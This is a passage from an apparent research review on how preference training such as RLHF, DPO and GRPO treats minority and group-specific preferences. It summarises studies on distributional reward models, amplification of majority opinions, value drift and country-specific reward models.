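Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. Their response to it, distributional preference learning, replaces each response's single score with a probability distribution over scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each response, and the probability that y1 wins is:

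Φ((μ1 − μ2) / √(σ1² + σ2²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

A second version predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of scores. Either version can estimate r², the proportion of the variation in reward that comes from the responses themselves. The rest comes from hidden context.

They tested the method on HH, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. For the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The method thus detected that annotators had used two standards in the combined data, although its input didn't include which standard applied to each choice.

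Researchers can also use the estimated spread to make a reward model favor harmful answers less often. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data rated the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The rate was 13.4% when the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% with this method, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

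When groups have different norms, a wide range is mainly a warning that people probably disagree about a response. It doesn't show who disagrees or what they would prefer. If the blunt and the deferential message both divide people, cautious scoring could even penalise both and favour something in between.

The estimate of the spread also depends on assumptions. A win rate of 0.66 fits both a mean difference of 0.41 with a combined spread of 1 and a mean difference of 0.82 with a spread of 2, so the model has to use other comparisons and the assumed shape of the distribution to tell the two apart. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of estimators cannot reliably recover the variance of people's reward gaps from anonymous data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* continues this approach and reports better reward models and policies than other methods on four datasets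 in which people's preferences diverge.

### A limit on any single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on how badly a pooled reward must fit a particular group. In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. If φ is the vector of weights learned from everyone and φ_u the vector that fits group u, then:

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − w_u) / 4D

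Here w_u is the group's share of the judgments, ε measures how much more its preferences differ from the others' than the others' differ from one another, and D limits the size of the features. If two groups are equally distinctive, the bound is more than twice as high for the one with 30% of the judgments as for the one with 70%. A second theorem extends the bound to the trained policy: the group gets less reward than it would from a policy trained on its preferences alone, and the minimum shortfall again grows with its distinctiveness and shrinks with its share.

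Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it covers only a narrow case. A single policy that doesn't depend on who is asking can't be ideal for people who want opposite things, and learning several rewards doesn't change that by itself.

In their first experiment, the minority lost out even though short, positive reviews would have suited everyone. They trained GPT-2 to write film reviews using pooled preferences, 80% from a simulated group that wanted positive reviews of any length and 20% from one that wanted short reviews of any tone. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. Their own method, which trains for whichever group is currently worst off, produced reviews that were both short and positive. In a separate test with simulated users, the pooled reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70% when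 the groups were equal in size to 42% when the majority was ten times larger.

### What DPO did to minority answers

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, tracked minority answers during training. They took 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa from GlobalOpinionQA. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into short dialogues with one reply for each possible answer. For each preference pair, they drew the preferred reply in proportion to how many people in the country gave that answer, and the rejected reply at random from the others. They trained a separate model for each country, so "minority" means the least common answer within one country.

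After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers applied DPO to GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) and Pythia-2.8B. They tracked the reward margin, which is positive if training has made the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The margin rose when the preferred reply gave the majority's answer, but it stayed negative and kept falling when the preferred reply gave the minority's answer, so training pushed the models away from replies labeled as preferred.

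Their remedy, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), splits a reply into two steps. The model first predicts a belief b, such as "somewhat good job", and then writes a reply y that expresses it:

p(y | x) = Σ_b p(b | x) · p(y | b, x)

One part of GDPO's loss moves the predicted beliefs towards the country's survey results. The other applies DPO to pairs of replies and includes the preferred reply's belief in the input, so people who disagree no longer supply contradictory labels for the same input. Reward margins rose under GDPO for both majority and minority answers.

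The table gives the average distance between each model's beliefs and the survey results, where 0 means identical distributions.

| Country | GPT-2 Large: SFT | DPO | GDPO | Pythia-2.8B: SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

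Supervised fine-tuning brought the models fairly close to the spread of opinion in each country. DPO then moved them away from it, even though its preferred replies followed the same spread. This comparison matters most for the question of overwriting because it shows that the models had learned something about the less common answers before DPO displaced them.

GDPO's advantage is less surprising because it trains directly on the survey distribution that the researchers then tested it against. Used alone, the part of the loss that matches beliefs closed much of the gap, while the part that trains the replies did not. The written replies were also less reliable than the beliefs. For the United States, GPT-4o judged that Pythia's reply expressed its predicted belief 58% of the time with GDPO and 47% with DPO. On real Amazon reviews of 692 films, with star ratings as beliefs, GDPO again came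 closest to the true distribution.

Both models are small and old, and the dialogues are synthetic. Larger models might write much more consistent replies, but the labels would still conflict under DPO. The method also requires knowing the belief behind each preference, which most datasets don't record. Yao and colleagues suggest using another model to infer the beliefs.

### Is averaging itself unfair?

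*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) objects to the procedure of pooled training as well as its results. It argues that a fair procedure should preserve each group's distinct preferences while the reward model is learning, which pooled training by design does not do. Its experiment used 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters in three groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model agreed with the raters 46.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Separate models for three automatically detected clusters raised agreement to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

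The paper describes this as a majority dominating minorities, but each simulated group had 20 raters. The pooled model agreed with one group 56% of the time and with the other two only about 40%, so an imbalance can arise even when groups are the same size. The experiment was very small, used a simple logistic regression as its reward model, and did not train a language model on the result.

Being in a minority is also more common than a single comparison suggests. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the same user can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. If 60% of people were in the majority on each of these, and the three were independent, only 22% would be in the majority on all of them. A model that followed the majority on every feature would give the other 78% at least one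 feature they did not want.

### When pooling works

A pooled win rate of 0.66 can also come from people who all have the same preference. If everyone prefers y1 but picks y2 a third of the time through haste or inattention, a policy that writes y1 99.9% of the time gives everybody what they want. Slocum and colleagues accept that where disagreement is random error, overweighting the majority removes noise, as a majority vote does. They cite a disagreement rate of 37% between raters in HH, much of which researchers attribute to noise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* takes the opposite view, citing studies in which disagreement reflected real differences between people. The two positions call for different training, and anonymous win rates can't show which is right for a given dataset.

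Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling recovers the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. Random carelessness may come close to meeting this condition. Group norms violate it, because people in A and B deviate in opposite directions on bluntness and hardly at all on clarity.

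Both groups want clarity, so pooling their judgments helps both. Using 1,000 judgments instead of B's own 300 reduces the random error in the estimated value of clarity by a factor of about 1.8. Shirali and colleagues also note that a common standard may matter more than individual preferences on some subjects, such as factual accuracy and safety.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator prefers the same one. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so a large number of other comparisons can outweigh the unanimous one.

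## How the share of each group's answers shapes the model

The theory of pooled preferences predicts that a group supplying most of the judgments will get an even larger share of the model's answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect. They built training data with a known share of answers from each of two groups, trained three models on it in five ways, and counted how often each model's answers matched each group's.

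### The experiment

The questions came from OpinionQA, the set of Pew survey questions on American opinion. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. On these questions, a model answer that falls on one group's side is always on the opposite side from the other group's most common answer. The study therefore cannot show whether a group benefits from the opinions it shares with the other.

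The researchers trained on half of the questions in each set and kept the other half out of training. A language model reworded each training question in 25 ways, and the researchers paired every rewording with one group's most common answer. They made eleven mixtures, varying the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

They used three base models, which had learned from text but had received no further training: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Each model went through SFT, sometimes followed by one or both of two other methods:

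- In SFT, the mixture determines how often the model imitates each group's answer.
- In DPO, each pair contains both groups' answers, and the mixture determines how often each group's answer is the preferred one.
- In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a batch of eight answers to a question. A reward favours those that match one group's answer, which the researchers draw at random according to the mixture. Training then makes the answers that score above the batch's average more likely. The "group" in the name is the batch, not a group of people.

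The five training paths were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mixture of the two groups' answers, so the last stage usually started from a model that favoured neither.

### Measuring amplification

Let n1 and n2 be the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's most common answer, and let p be the first group's share of the training data. The two scores are:

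agreement = n1 / (n1 + n2)

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5

After SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama's agreement score was 0.72, meaning it gave the Democratic answer on about 72 of the 100 covered questions. Its amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. With 40% Democratic answers, agreement was 0.26, so the Republican majority was amplified by 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

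Liu and colleagues average amplification over the eight mixtures from 10% to 90%, leaving out 50%. A model that always gives the larger group's answer would average +25 points, one that matches the mixture exactly would average 0, and one that stays at 50% whatever the mixture would average −25. The table shows their results averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
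|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

All five paths amplified the imbalance on covered questions. Of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups, only Qwen on education with DPO last had a negative score (−5.7). The result also held across random seeds, when training all the weights instead of an adapter, and when starting from instruction-tuned models.

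One likely reason is that a model tends to learn one answer to each question. If the labels were assigned at random across each question's 25 rewordings, a 60% Democratic mixture would give about 85% of the questions more Democratic labels than Republican ones. A model that learned the more common answer to each question would then have an agreement score of about 0.85, even if it had no preference for Democrats as such.

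The scoring also contributes to the amplification, because it counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question reproduces a 60% mixture perfectly, yet its agreement score is 1. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full distributions of answers. Amplification was smaller but remained on all five paths, and it fell most after SFT.

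That check has a weakness too, because the two groups' distributions are often similar. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that gives this option a probability of 0.7 is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are, and it receives a fully Democratic score on the distribution-based measure. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size and the ranking of the paths depend on the scoring.

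A model with an agreement score of 0.5 can still give one-sided answers to individual questions. On a confidence scale from 0 to 1, models trained on an even mixture scored below 0.25 after SFT alone, but between 0.7 and just over 0.9 when training included DPO. A model trained with DPO may side firmly with Democrats on half the questions and with Republicans on the rest, so on each question it almost never gives the other group's answer.

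### Why GRPO amplified less

The two paths that ended in GRPO amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO learns only from differences within a batch. If the model picks the same option in all eight answers, they earn nearly the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves almost nothing to learn from. DPO makes the model very confident, so it gives mostly identical answers during a GRPO stage that follows. The low amplification may therefore reflect weak learning more than fairness to the smaller group.

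Reasoning before answering also reduced amplification. Agreement with a group rose roughly in line with its share of the training mixture, so the larger group still got more of the answers, but not much more than its share. However, the training changed too, because the SFT and DPO data now included reasoning that GPT-5.4 had written to support each answer. The result therefore doesn't show that asking an already trained model to think first would have the same effect.

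### Questions the training left out

On uncovered questions, the models still moved towards the group with more answers in the data, but less than proportionally. The movement was clearest when a group's share of the answers was between 30% and 70%, and levelled off outside that range. It was much weaker for education than for party or religion. The three models' average amplification ranged from −18 to −12 on education, and from −5.4 to +0.8 on party and religion. Between 8% and 19% of answers to uncovered questions matched neither group, and the agreement score excludes these.

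This apparent generalization from some of a group's opinions to others may partly reflect the order of the answer options. When Liu and colleagues reversed that order, the relationship usually reversed too, so that the more answers a group had in the training data, the less the model agreed with it. The models had apparently learned which option number to give as well as which opinion to express. This habit could carry over to new questions because survey options run in order along a scale. For example, the evangelical answer had the higher number on 67% of the covered religion questions, so a model that learned to favour high numbers could seem to agree with evangelicals on subjects it had learned nothing about.

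Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of the mixture. The range of agreement scores shrank by 0.04 to 0.19 after SFT alone and by 0.31 to 0.60 on three longer training paths. Instruction-tuned models that had never seen this data were also sensitive to option order, so this is a general problem with multiple-choice tests. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reviews other evidence that multiple-choice formats change models' answers. For this reason, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) supplements its multiple-choice test with open-text answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. Until someone repeats the mixture experiment with free text, the evidence for spread to questions the training data didn't cover is weaker than the evidence for amplification on questions it did cover.

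### Removing a leaning

Developers might try to correct a model that favours one group by training it on more balanced data. To test this, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama, whose answers to the party questions ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and then trained each version further on every mixture.

After a second round of SFT, agreement crossed 0.5 when Democrats supplied between 40% and 60% of the new answers, regardless of how one-sided the model had been before.

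DPO preserved more of the models' earlier leaning, and balanced data changed that leaning little. The model first trained only on Republican answers still favored Republicans after DPO on 60% Democratic answers. It was nearly balanced at 70% and favored Democrats at 80% and above. The group disadvantaged by the earlier training therefore needed more than half of the new data to regain equal treatment.

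GRPO could not bring the same model near balance even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. If none of the eight answers in a batch is Democratic, they all earn zero and training has nothing to reinforce. The most Democratic model came near balance only when at least 80% of the rewarded answers were Republican.

Training paths that used both DPO and GRPO after SFT were the least reliable. The table shows how many of the eleven starting versions never reached balance, whatever mixture was used in the last stage.

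| Path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Training with GRPO after DPO produced the least amplification, but it also kept the most of an existing leaning. So if the model had already stopped expressing a group's views, a low amplification score gives little reason to expect those views to return.

These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the training method, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. Some of SFT's ability to reset a model could come from the larger steps. But developers often use higher rates for SFT, so the result may well hold in practice.

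### Equal scores, unequal stability

Two models can agree with Democrats equally often but react very differently when pushed the other way. Liu and colleagues tested 297 versions of Llama with five kinds of push. They measured the flip rate, which is how often a model switched to the other group's answer on questions where it had sided with its favoured group. The table covers models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training.

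| Push towards Republican answers | Neutral after first stage | Democratic after first stage | Republican after first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions or endorses the answer | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Prompt orders the model to give the answer | 39% | 14% | 2% |
| Researchers alter the model's internal activations | 30% | 8% | 5% |
| Researchers halve the last stage's weight changes | 13% | 1% | 59% |
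| Researchers train on 40 opposing examples | 29% | 26% | 37% |

A clear leaning in the first stage of training, in either direction, made a model harder to move with a prompt. When the last stage had reversed a Republican leaning, though, halving the changes it made to the weights brought back the Republican answer on 59% of the questions. The later training had outweighed the earlier training without erasing it. This suggests that a displaced norm can still be recovered for some time.

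The contrast between models with a clear first stage and those with a neutral one also appeared in Qwen and OLMo, except when the researchers altered the activations. A developer therefore cannot tell from an agreement score alone how firm a model's leaning is, and would also need to know the order of its training.

### Passing a leaning to another model

Companies often train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama teachers that leaned towards opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests: WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). None of the questions were about opinions. They trained three smaller models on the answers.

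Students of opposing teachers leaned in opposite directions relative to each other. The average gap between them was positive for every training path, pair of groups, test and student model, but small. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on covered questions, while their students' scores differed by an average of 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model.

Some of this transfer may again come from a habit of choosing certain option numbers. Opposing teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they answered "1" on WinoGrande, and a student could copy that habit and repeat it when answering a survey. This would not explain the transfer through GSM8K, where the teachers wrote out solutions instead of choosing options. The experiment is a reason to check student models for leanings, though the effect was far too weak to reproduce the teacher's.

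### When a model's values form

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models during training using 550 open-ended prompts from the PRISM conversations, covering eleven subjects such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, each model wrote five responses to every prompt, and GPT-4o classified each response as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the subject. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

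Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances early and strongly. Llama-3-3B became 38 points more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, it became 15 points more supportive. These shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset. Of the examples about immigration, 72% in WildChat were neutral, many of them refusals, and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration.

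Preference training on two popular datasets, HH and UltraFeedback, then changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected responses usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

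To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. DPO on these pairs raised Llama's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive response was preferred, and its opposition by 46 points when the labels were reversed. The same training raised Qwen3-4B's support by 56 points and its opposition by 16. They conclude that DPO strengthens a stance that SFT already favoured but only partly instils the opposite one. However, DPO made Llama 90 points more opposed to abortion, although the model had been mostly neutral on it.

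Both studies found that SFT sets a model's leaning, that DPO carries some of it forward, and that reinforcement learning can leave it almost unchanged. In *Value Drifts*, PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly moved immigration stances even with opposing pairs. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty, and it still failed to move the wholly Republican model, so a shortage of opposing answers to reward can also keep a leaning in place. Step sizes also complicate the comparison of DPO and PPO in *Value Drifts*, because the learning rate was 20 times higher for DPO.

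The studies seem to conflict on whether preference training changes a model's values at all, but their data differ. Every DPO pair in the experiment by Liu and colleagues set one group's answer against the other's, while most pairs in ordinary datasets do not. A group's influence on the model may therefore depend less on its share of the annotators than on its share of the pairs that separate the groups' views.

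Ordinary preference data may still harm group norms, because the differences in tone and style that Bhatia and colleagues found in the pairs may be what some groups care about. A model could go from refusing the uncle deferentially to refusing him bluntly without changing its stance on any political subject.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may shape more than a model's opinions. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only SFT behaved very similarly to the finished models on a range of safety tests. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families.

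### How lopsided real training data are

Real post-training data can be as uneven as the more extreme mixtures in the experiment. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort the training documents of OLMo 3, an open model, into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Among documents with a political leaning, about 86% in the SFT data and 82% in the DPO data leaned left.

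Across eight policy issues, the stances that OLMo 3 and two other models took correlated strongly with the stances in their training data (r = 0.88). But most of the base models already showed this correlation, so it doesn't measure how much the post-training data added.

Political documents are also rare in the OLMo 3 SFT data, where neutral documents outnumbered them by about 37 to 1. Liu and colleagues tested milder dilution by adding up to five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question. The first addition reduced amplification slightly, and adding more brought no consistent further reduction. But their ratios were well below 37 to 1, and a left-leaning document is a much less direct training signal than a survey question paired with one group's answer.

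## Experiments that train on one social group and test on others

A more direct test than one based on survey answers would train one model on group A's ratings of chatbot responses and another on group B's, then ask new people from both groups to judge both models. Several studies carry out part of this test, and they differ most in who judges the models.

### Models tuned on one group's ratings

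Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an uncensored model's responses to prompts about gender, some of them openly hostile to women. The model sometimes had instructions to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each participant rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

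The groups' ratings differed modestly. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating, so if 40% of women called a response toxic, about 35% of men would. Conservatives found the responses more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did. Participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five traits.

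For each comparison, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and trained a separate model on each set, using DPO and low-rank adapters. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

| Models compared | Trait | Average difference |
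|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on White participants' ratings, minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The second means the judge found emotional awareness in about 5 more responses out of 100 when the ratings came from liberals.

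That difference should be judged against the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. But training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, and the political and ethnic gaps are more than half that size.

The gaps between models trained on different groups' ratings did not spread measurably from one trait to the other. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity. But the overall effect of training, which reflects what the participants had in common, did spread. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional-awareness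 ratings did, and training on emotional-awareness ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.15.

No participant saw the trained models' responses. The study therefore shows that the models differ, but not that conservatives would like the liberal-trained model less than their own, which it would need to show to measure transfer or interference. The AI judge also applies a single idea of emotional awareness to every response. If liberals and conservatives mean different things by it, two models could differ in ways each group would notice and still get similar scores. Two human experts agreed with the judge about 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 responses.

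The ratings were noisy. Within each group, agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some groups were also small, such as the 138 Black participants, who supplied 690 ratings per trait. All seven base models picked up the same pattern, but they learned from the same ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that another sample of 138 people would contain it. The experiment didn't train two models on random halves of a single group, which would have shown how large a gap chance alone can produce.

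### Who benefits when everyone's ratings are pooled

Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined toxicity ratings when people disagreed about a response, which happened in about 85% of cases. The table shows how much each method lowered the trained models' toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
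| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

Random tie-breaking and a small unanimous set may explain part of the advantage of keeping every rating. Each response had only about three raters, who chose among five levels, so many responses had no majority. The researchers broke these ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than picking one person's rating. The unanimous set probably did poorly because it contained only about 260 of the 1,761 responses. But the benefit doesn't come only from having more labels, since averaging also leaves one label per response and did almost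 as well as keeping every rating. An average of 1, 1 and 4 still reflects one rater's objection, whereas a majority vote discards it.

Lower toxicity can also fail to serve the people who were outvoted. A minority that found certain blunt responses acceptable would consider the reduction a loss, even though the judge's score would improve.

Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, ask more directly whether pooled training benefits some groups more than others, using simulated people. They created 5,000 residents of a "10th Village", with ages, incomes, education and personalities drawn from United States census data and psychological studies. Each resident chose between responses to ten everyday problems. The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on all 50,000 choices, with no information about who had made them. Another copy of Llama 3 8B then scored responses from before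 and after training, from 0 to 1, on how well they matched what each resident had preferred.

Improvement was 0.075 lower for social and relationship problems than for problems with money and work. More educated residents improved slightly more, by 0.0008 for each unit of education, or 0.0019 when the problem was social. Age, income and occupation made no significant difference. Berber and Oğuztüzün regard the education effect as a compounding advantage, because more educated residents were already less bothered by their problems. However, the effect of one unit of education is about a ninetieth the size of the difference between types of problem, and with 50,000 choices even a negligible effect can be statistically significant.

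The education pattern persisted when the judge received a random profile or none, so the judge's stereotype of educated people probably doesn't fully explain it. The pattern could still come from the simulation, because a language model made the residents' choices. Everyone contributed to the training data, so the experiment measures how unequally people benefit from pooled training, not how one group's ratings affect another group.

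### One country's raters against a general reward model

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) started from a general reward model trained on broad preference data and fine-tuned a copy for each of seven countries in PRISM: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they treat as the majority. In each country, 85% of the participants supplied the training pairs and the other 15% supplied the test pairs, so each model was tested on people it hadn't been trained on. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the participant preferred, and guessing would give 50%.

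Fine-tuning a small general model from the OpenAssistant project on a country's data raised average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%. Oh and colleagues then looked only at the pairs where a country's raters had disagreed with the general model, about 41% of the total. The general model scores 0% on these pairs by definition, and fine-tuning raised accuracy to only 27.4%.

These averages also imply that accuracy on the remaining pairs, where the raters and the general model had agreed, fell from 100% to about 87%. Fine-tuning therefore corrected about 27% of the general model's wrong predictions and made about 13% of its right ones wrong. Across all pairs, it gained about 11 points of accuracy and lost about 8, for a modest average improvement of 3.6 points.

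### Filtering and weighting

To get more from the country-specific pairs, Oh and colleagues use the general model's own scores to decide which pairs to train on and how much each should count. Let y+ be the response that a participant preferred, y− the one the participant rejected, and r_glo the general model's reward. The first step keeps a pair only if the general model gave the participant's choice a low enough probability:

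p_glo(y+ preferred to y−) = sigmoid(r_glo(x, y+) − r_glo(x, y−)) < τ

Setting the threshold τ to 0.5 keeps only the pairs on which the general model disagreed with the participant. A higher threshold also includes pairs on which the model weakly agreed.

The second step gives each pair a weight:

W = min(exp((r_glo(x, y+) − r_glo(x, y−)) / β), 1)

The weight multiplies that pair's term in the usual reward-model loss. It is 1 if the general model rates the participant's chosen response higher, and gets closer to zero the further the model rates the rejected response above the chosen one. The parameter β controls how quickly the weight falls as this gap grows, and is unrelated to the β in DPO.

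One South African participant asked how many countries use the death penalty. The participant gave 85 out of 100 to a response that stated a number and 30 to one that said a precise number was hard to provide. The general model gave these responses rewards of −0.06 and 1.02, respectively, so its probability for the participant's choice was about 0.25. The filter keeps this pair, and with β at 1 the pair's weight is exp(−1.08), or about 0.34.

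The table shows average accuracy for the small general model. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| Training on the country's data | All pairs | Raters disagreed with general model | Raters agreed with general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Disagreements only, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% | 35% |
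| Disagreements only, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Filtered and weighted, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

Training only on disagreements more than doubled accuracy on the disagreement set but made the model worse than guessing overall. Oh and colleagues describe this as excessive alignment with divergent opinions. But the last column suggests that the trained model had mostly learned to contradict the general model, without learning when this country's raters would do so. It departed from the general model's choice on 63% of the pairs where the raters did, and on about 65% of the pairs where they did not.

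That is a natural result of the filter, which left only examples that the general model had got wrong. The model trained on all the data did better in this respect, departing from the general model on 27% of one set and 13% of the other, so the disagreements contain some pattern that a model can learn. The weighted versions keep a similar ratio of about two to one and mainly change how often a model departs from the general one, although the tuned version's departures are slightly better targeted.

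Selecting pairs with the general model's help did improve the results. When the filter kept 58% of the pairs, the resulting models averaged 63.7%, against 60.3% for models trained on random subsets of the same size. The tuned models for Chile, Mexico and Canada also came much closer than the general model to their countries' survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA, while the Australian one did slightly worse. But Oh and colleagues ran the survey test only for countries where their method had already done best, and they didn't check whether the Chilean model matched Mexican answers equally well.

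### National taste, noise or a bad general model

A country's raters may disagree with a general model because they share a norm the model never learned, because one of them clicked carelessly, or because the model is wrong about a response that almost anyone would reject.

In one example from the study, a Canadian participant asked whether it was too late in life to start learning Japanese. The participant preferred an ordinary answer to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as though the model were asking the question. The general model strongly favoured the "I am 58" response. The participant's choice doesn't seem specifically Canadian. In another example, a Chilean participant scored two explanations of why cheating in exams is wrong at 94 and 93 out of 100. The general model ranked them the other way round, so a one-point difference was enough for the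 pair to count as a country-specific preference.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement may be annotator error, and say that their disagreement set should not be treated as a country's authentic values. The weights are based on the assumption that the more strongly the general model favors the other response, the more likely a participant's choice is to be an error. This assumption fails for the Canadian pair, where the participant was right but the weight is only about 0.002.

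A strongly held norm would be underweighted in the same way. If a general model scored blunt refusals 3 points above deferential ones, each judgment from group B in favour of deference would have a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.05. Twenty such judgments would count as much as one on which the general model agreed. The method therefore preserves mild differences better than the ones that matter most to a group.

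When Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, its average accuracy before any country-specific training was 62.6%, slightly above what the small model had reached after such training. Fine-tuning on each country's data raised it only to 62.9%. Much of what the small model learned from Chileans or Israelis was apparently not specific to their countries, since the stronger model had already learned it without their data.

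The remaining differences between countries are hard to interpret because the tests are small. Mexico's accuracy changes in steps of 0.8 points, which implies that each step is one test pair out of only about 122. Some countries had just over 20 participants, and 15% of 20 people is three, so a country's results could depend heavily on the habits of a few individuals.

### Predicting the choices of people nobody trained on

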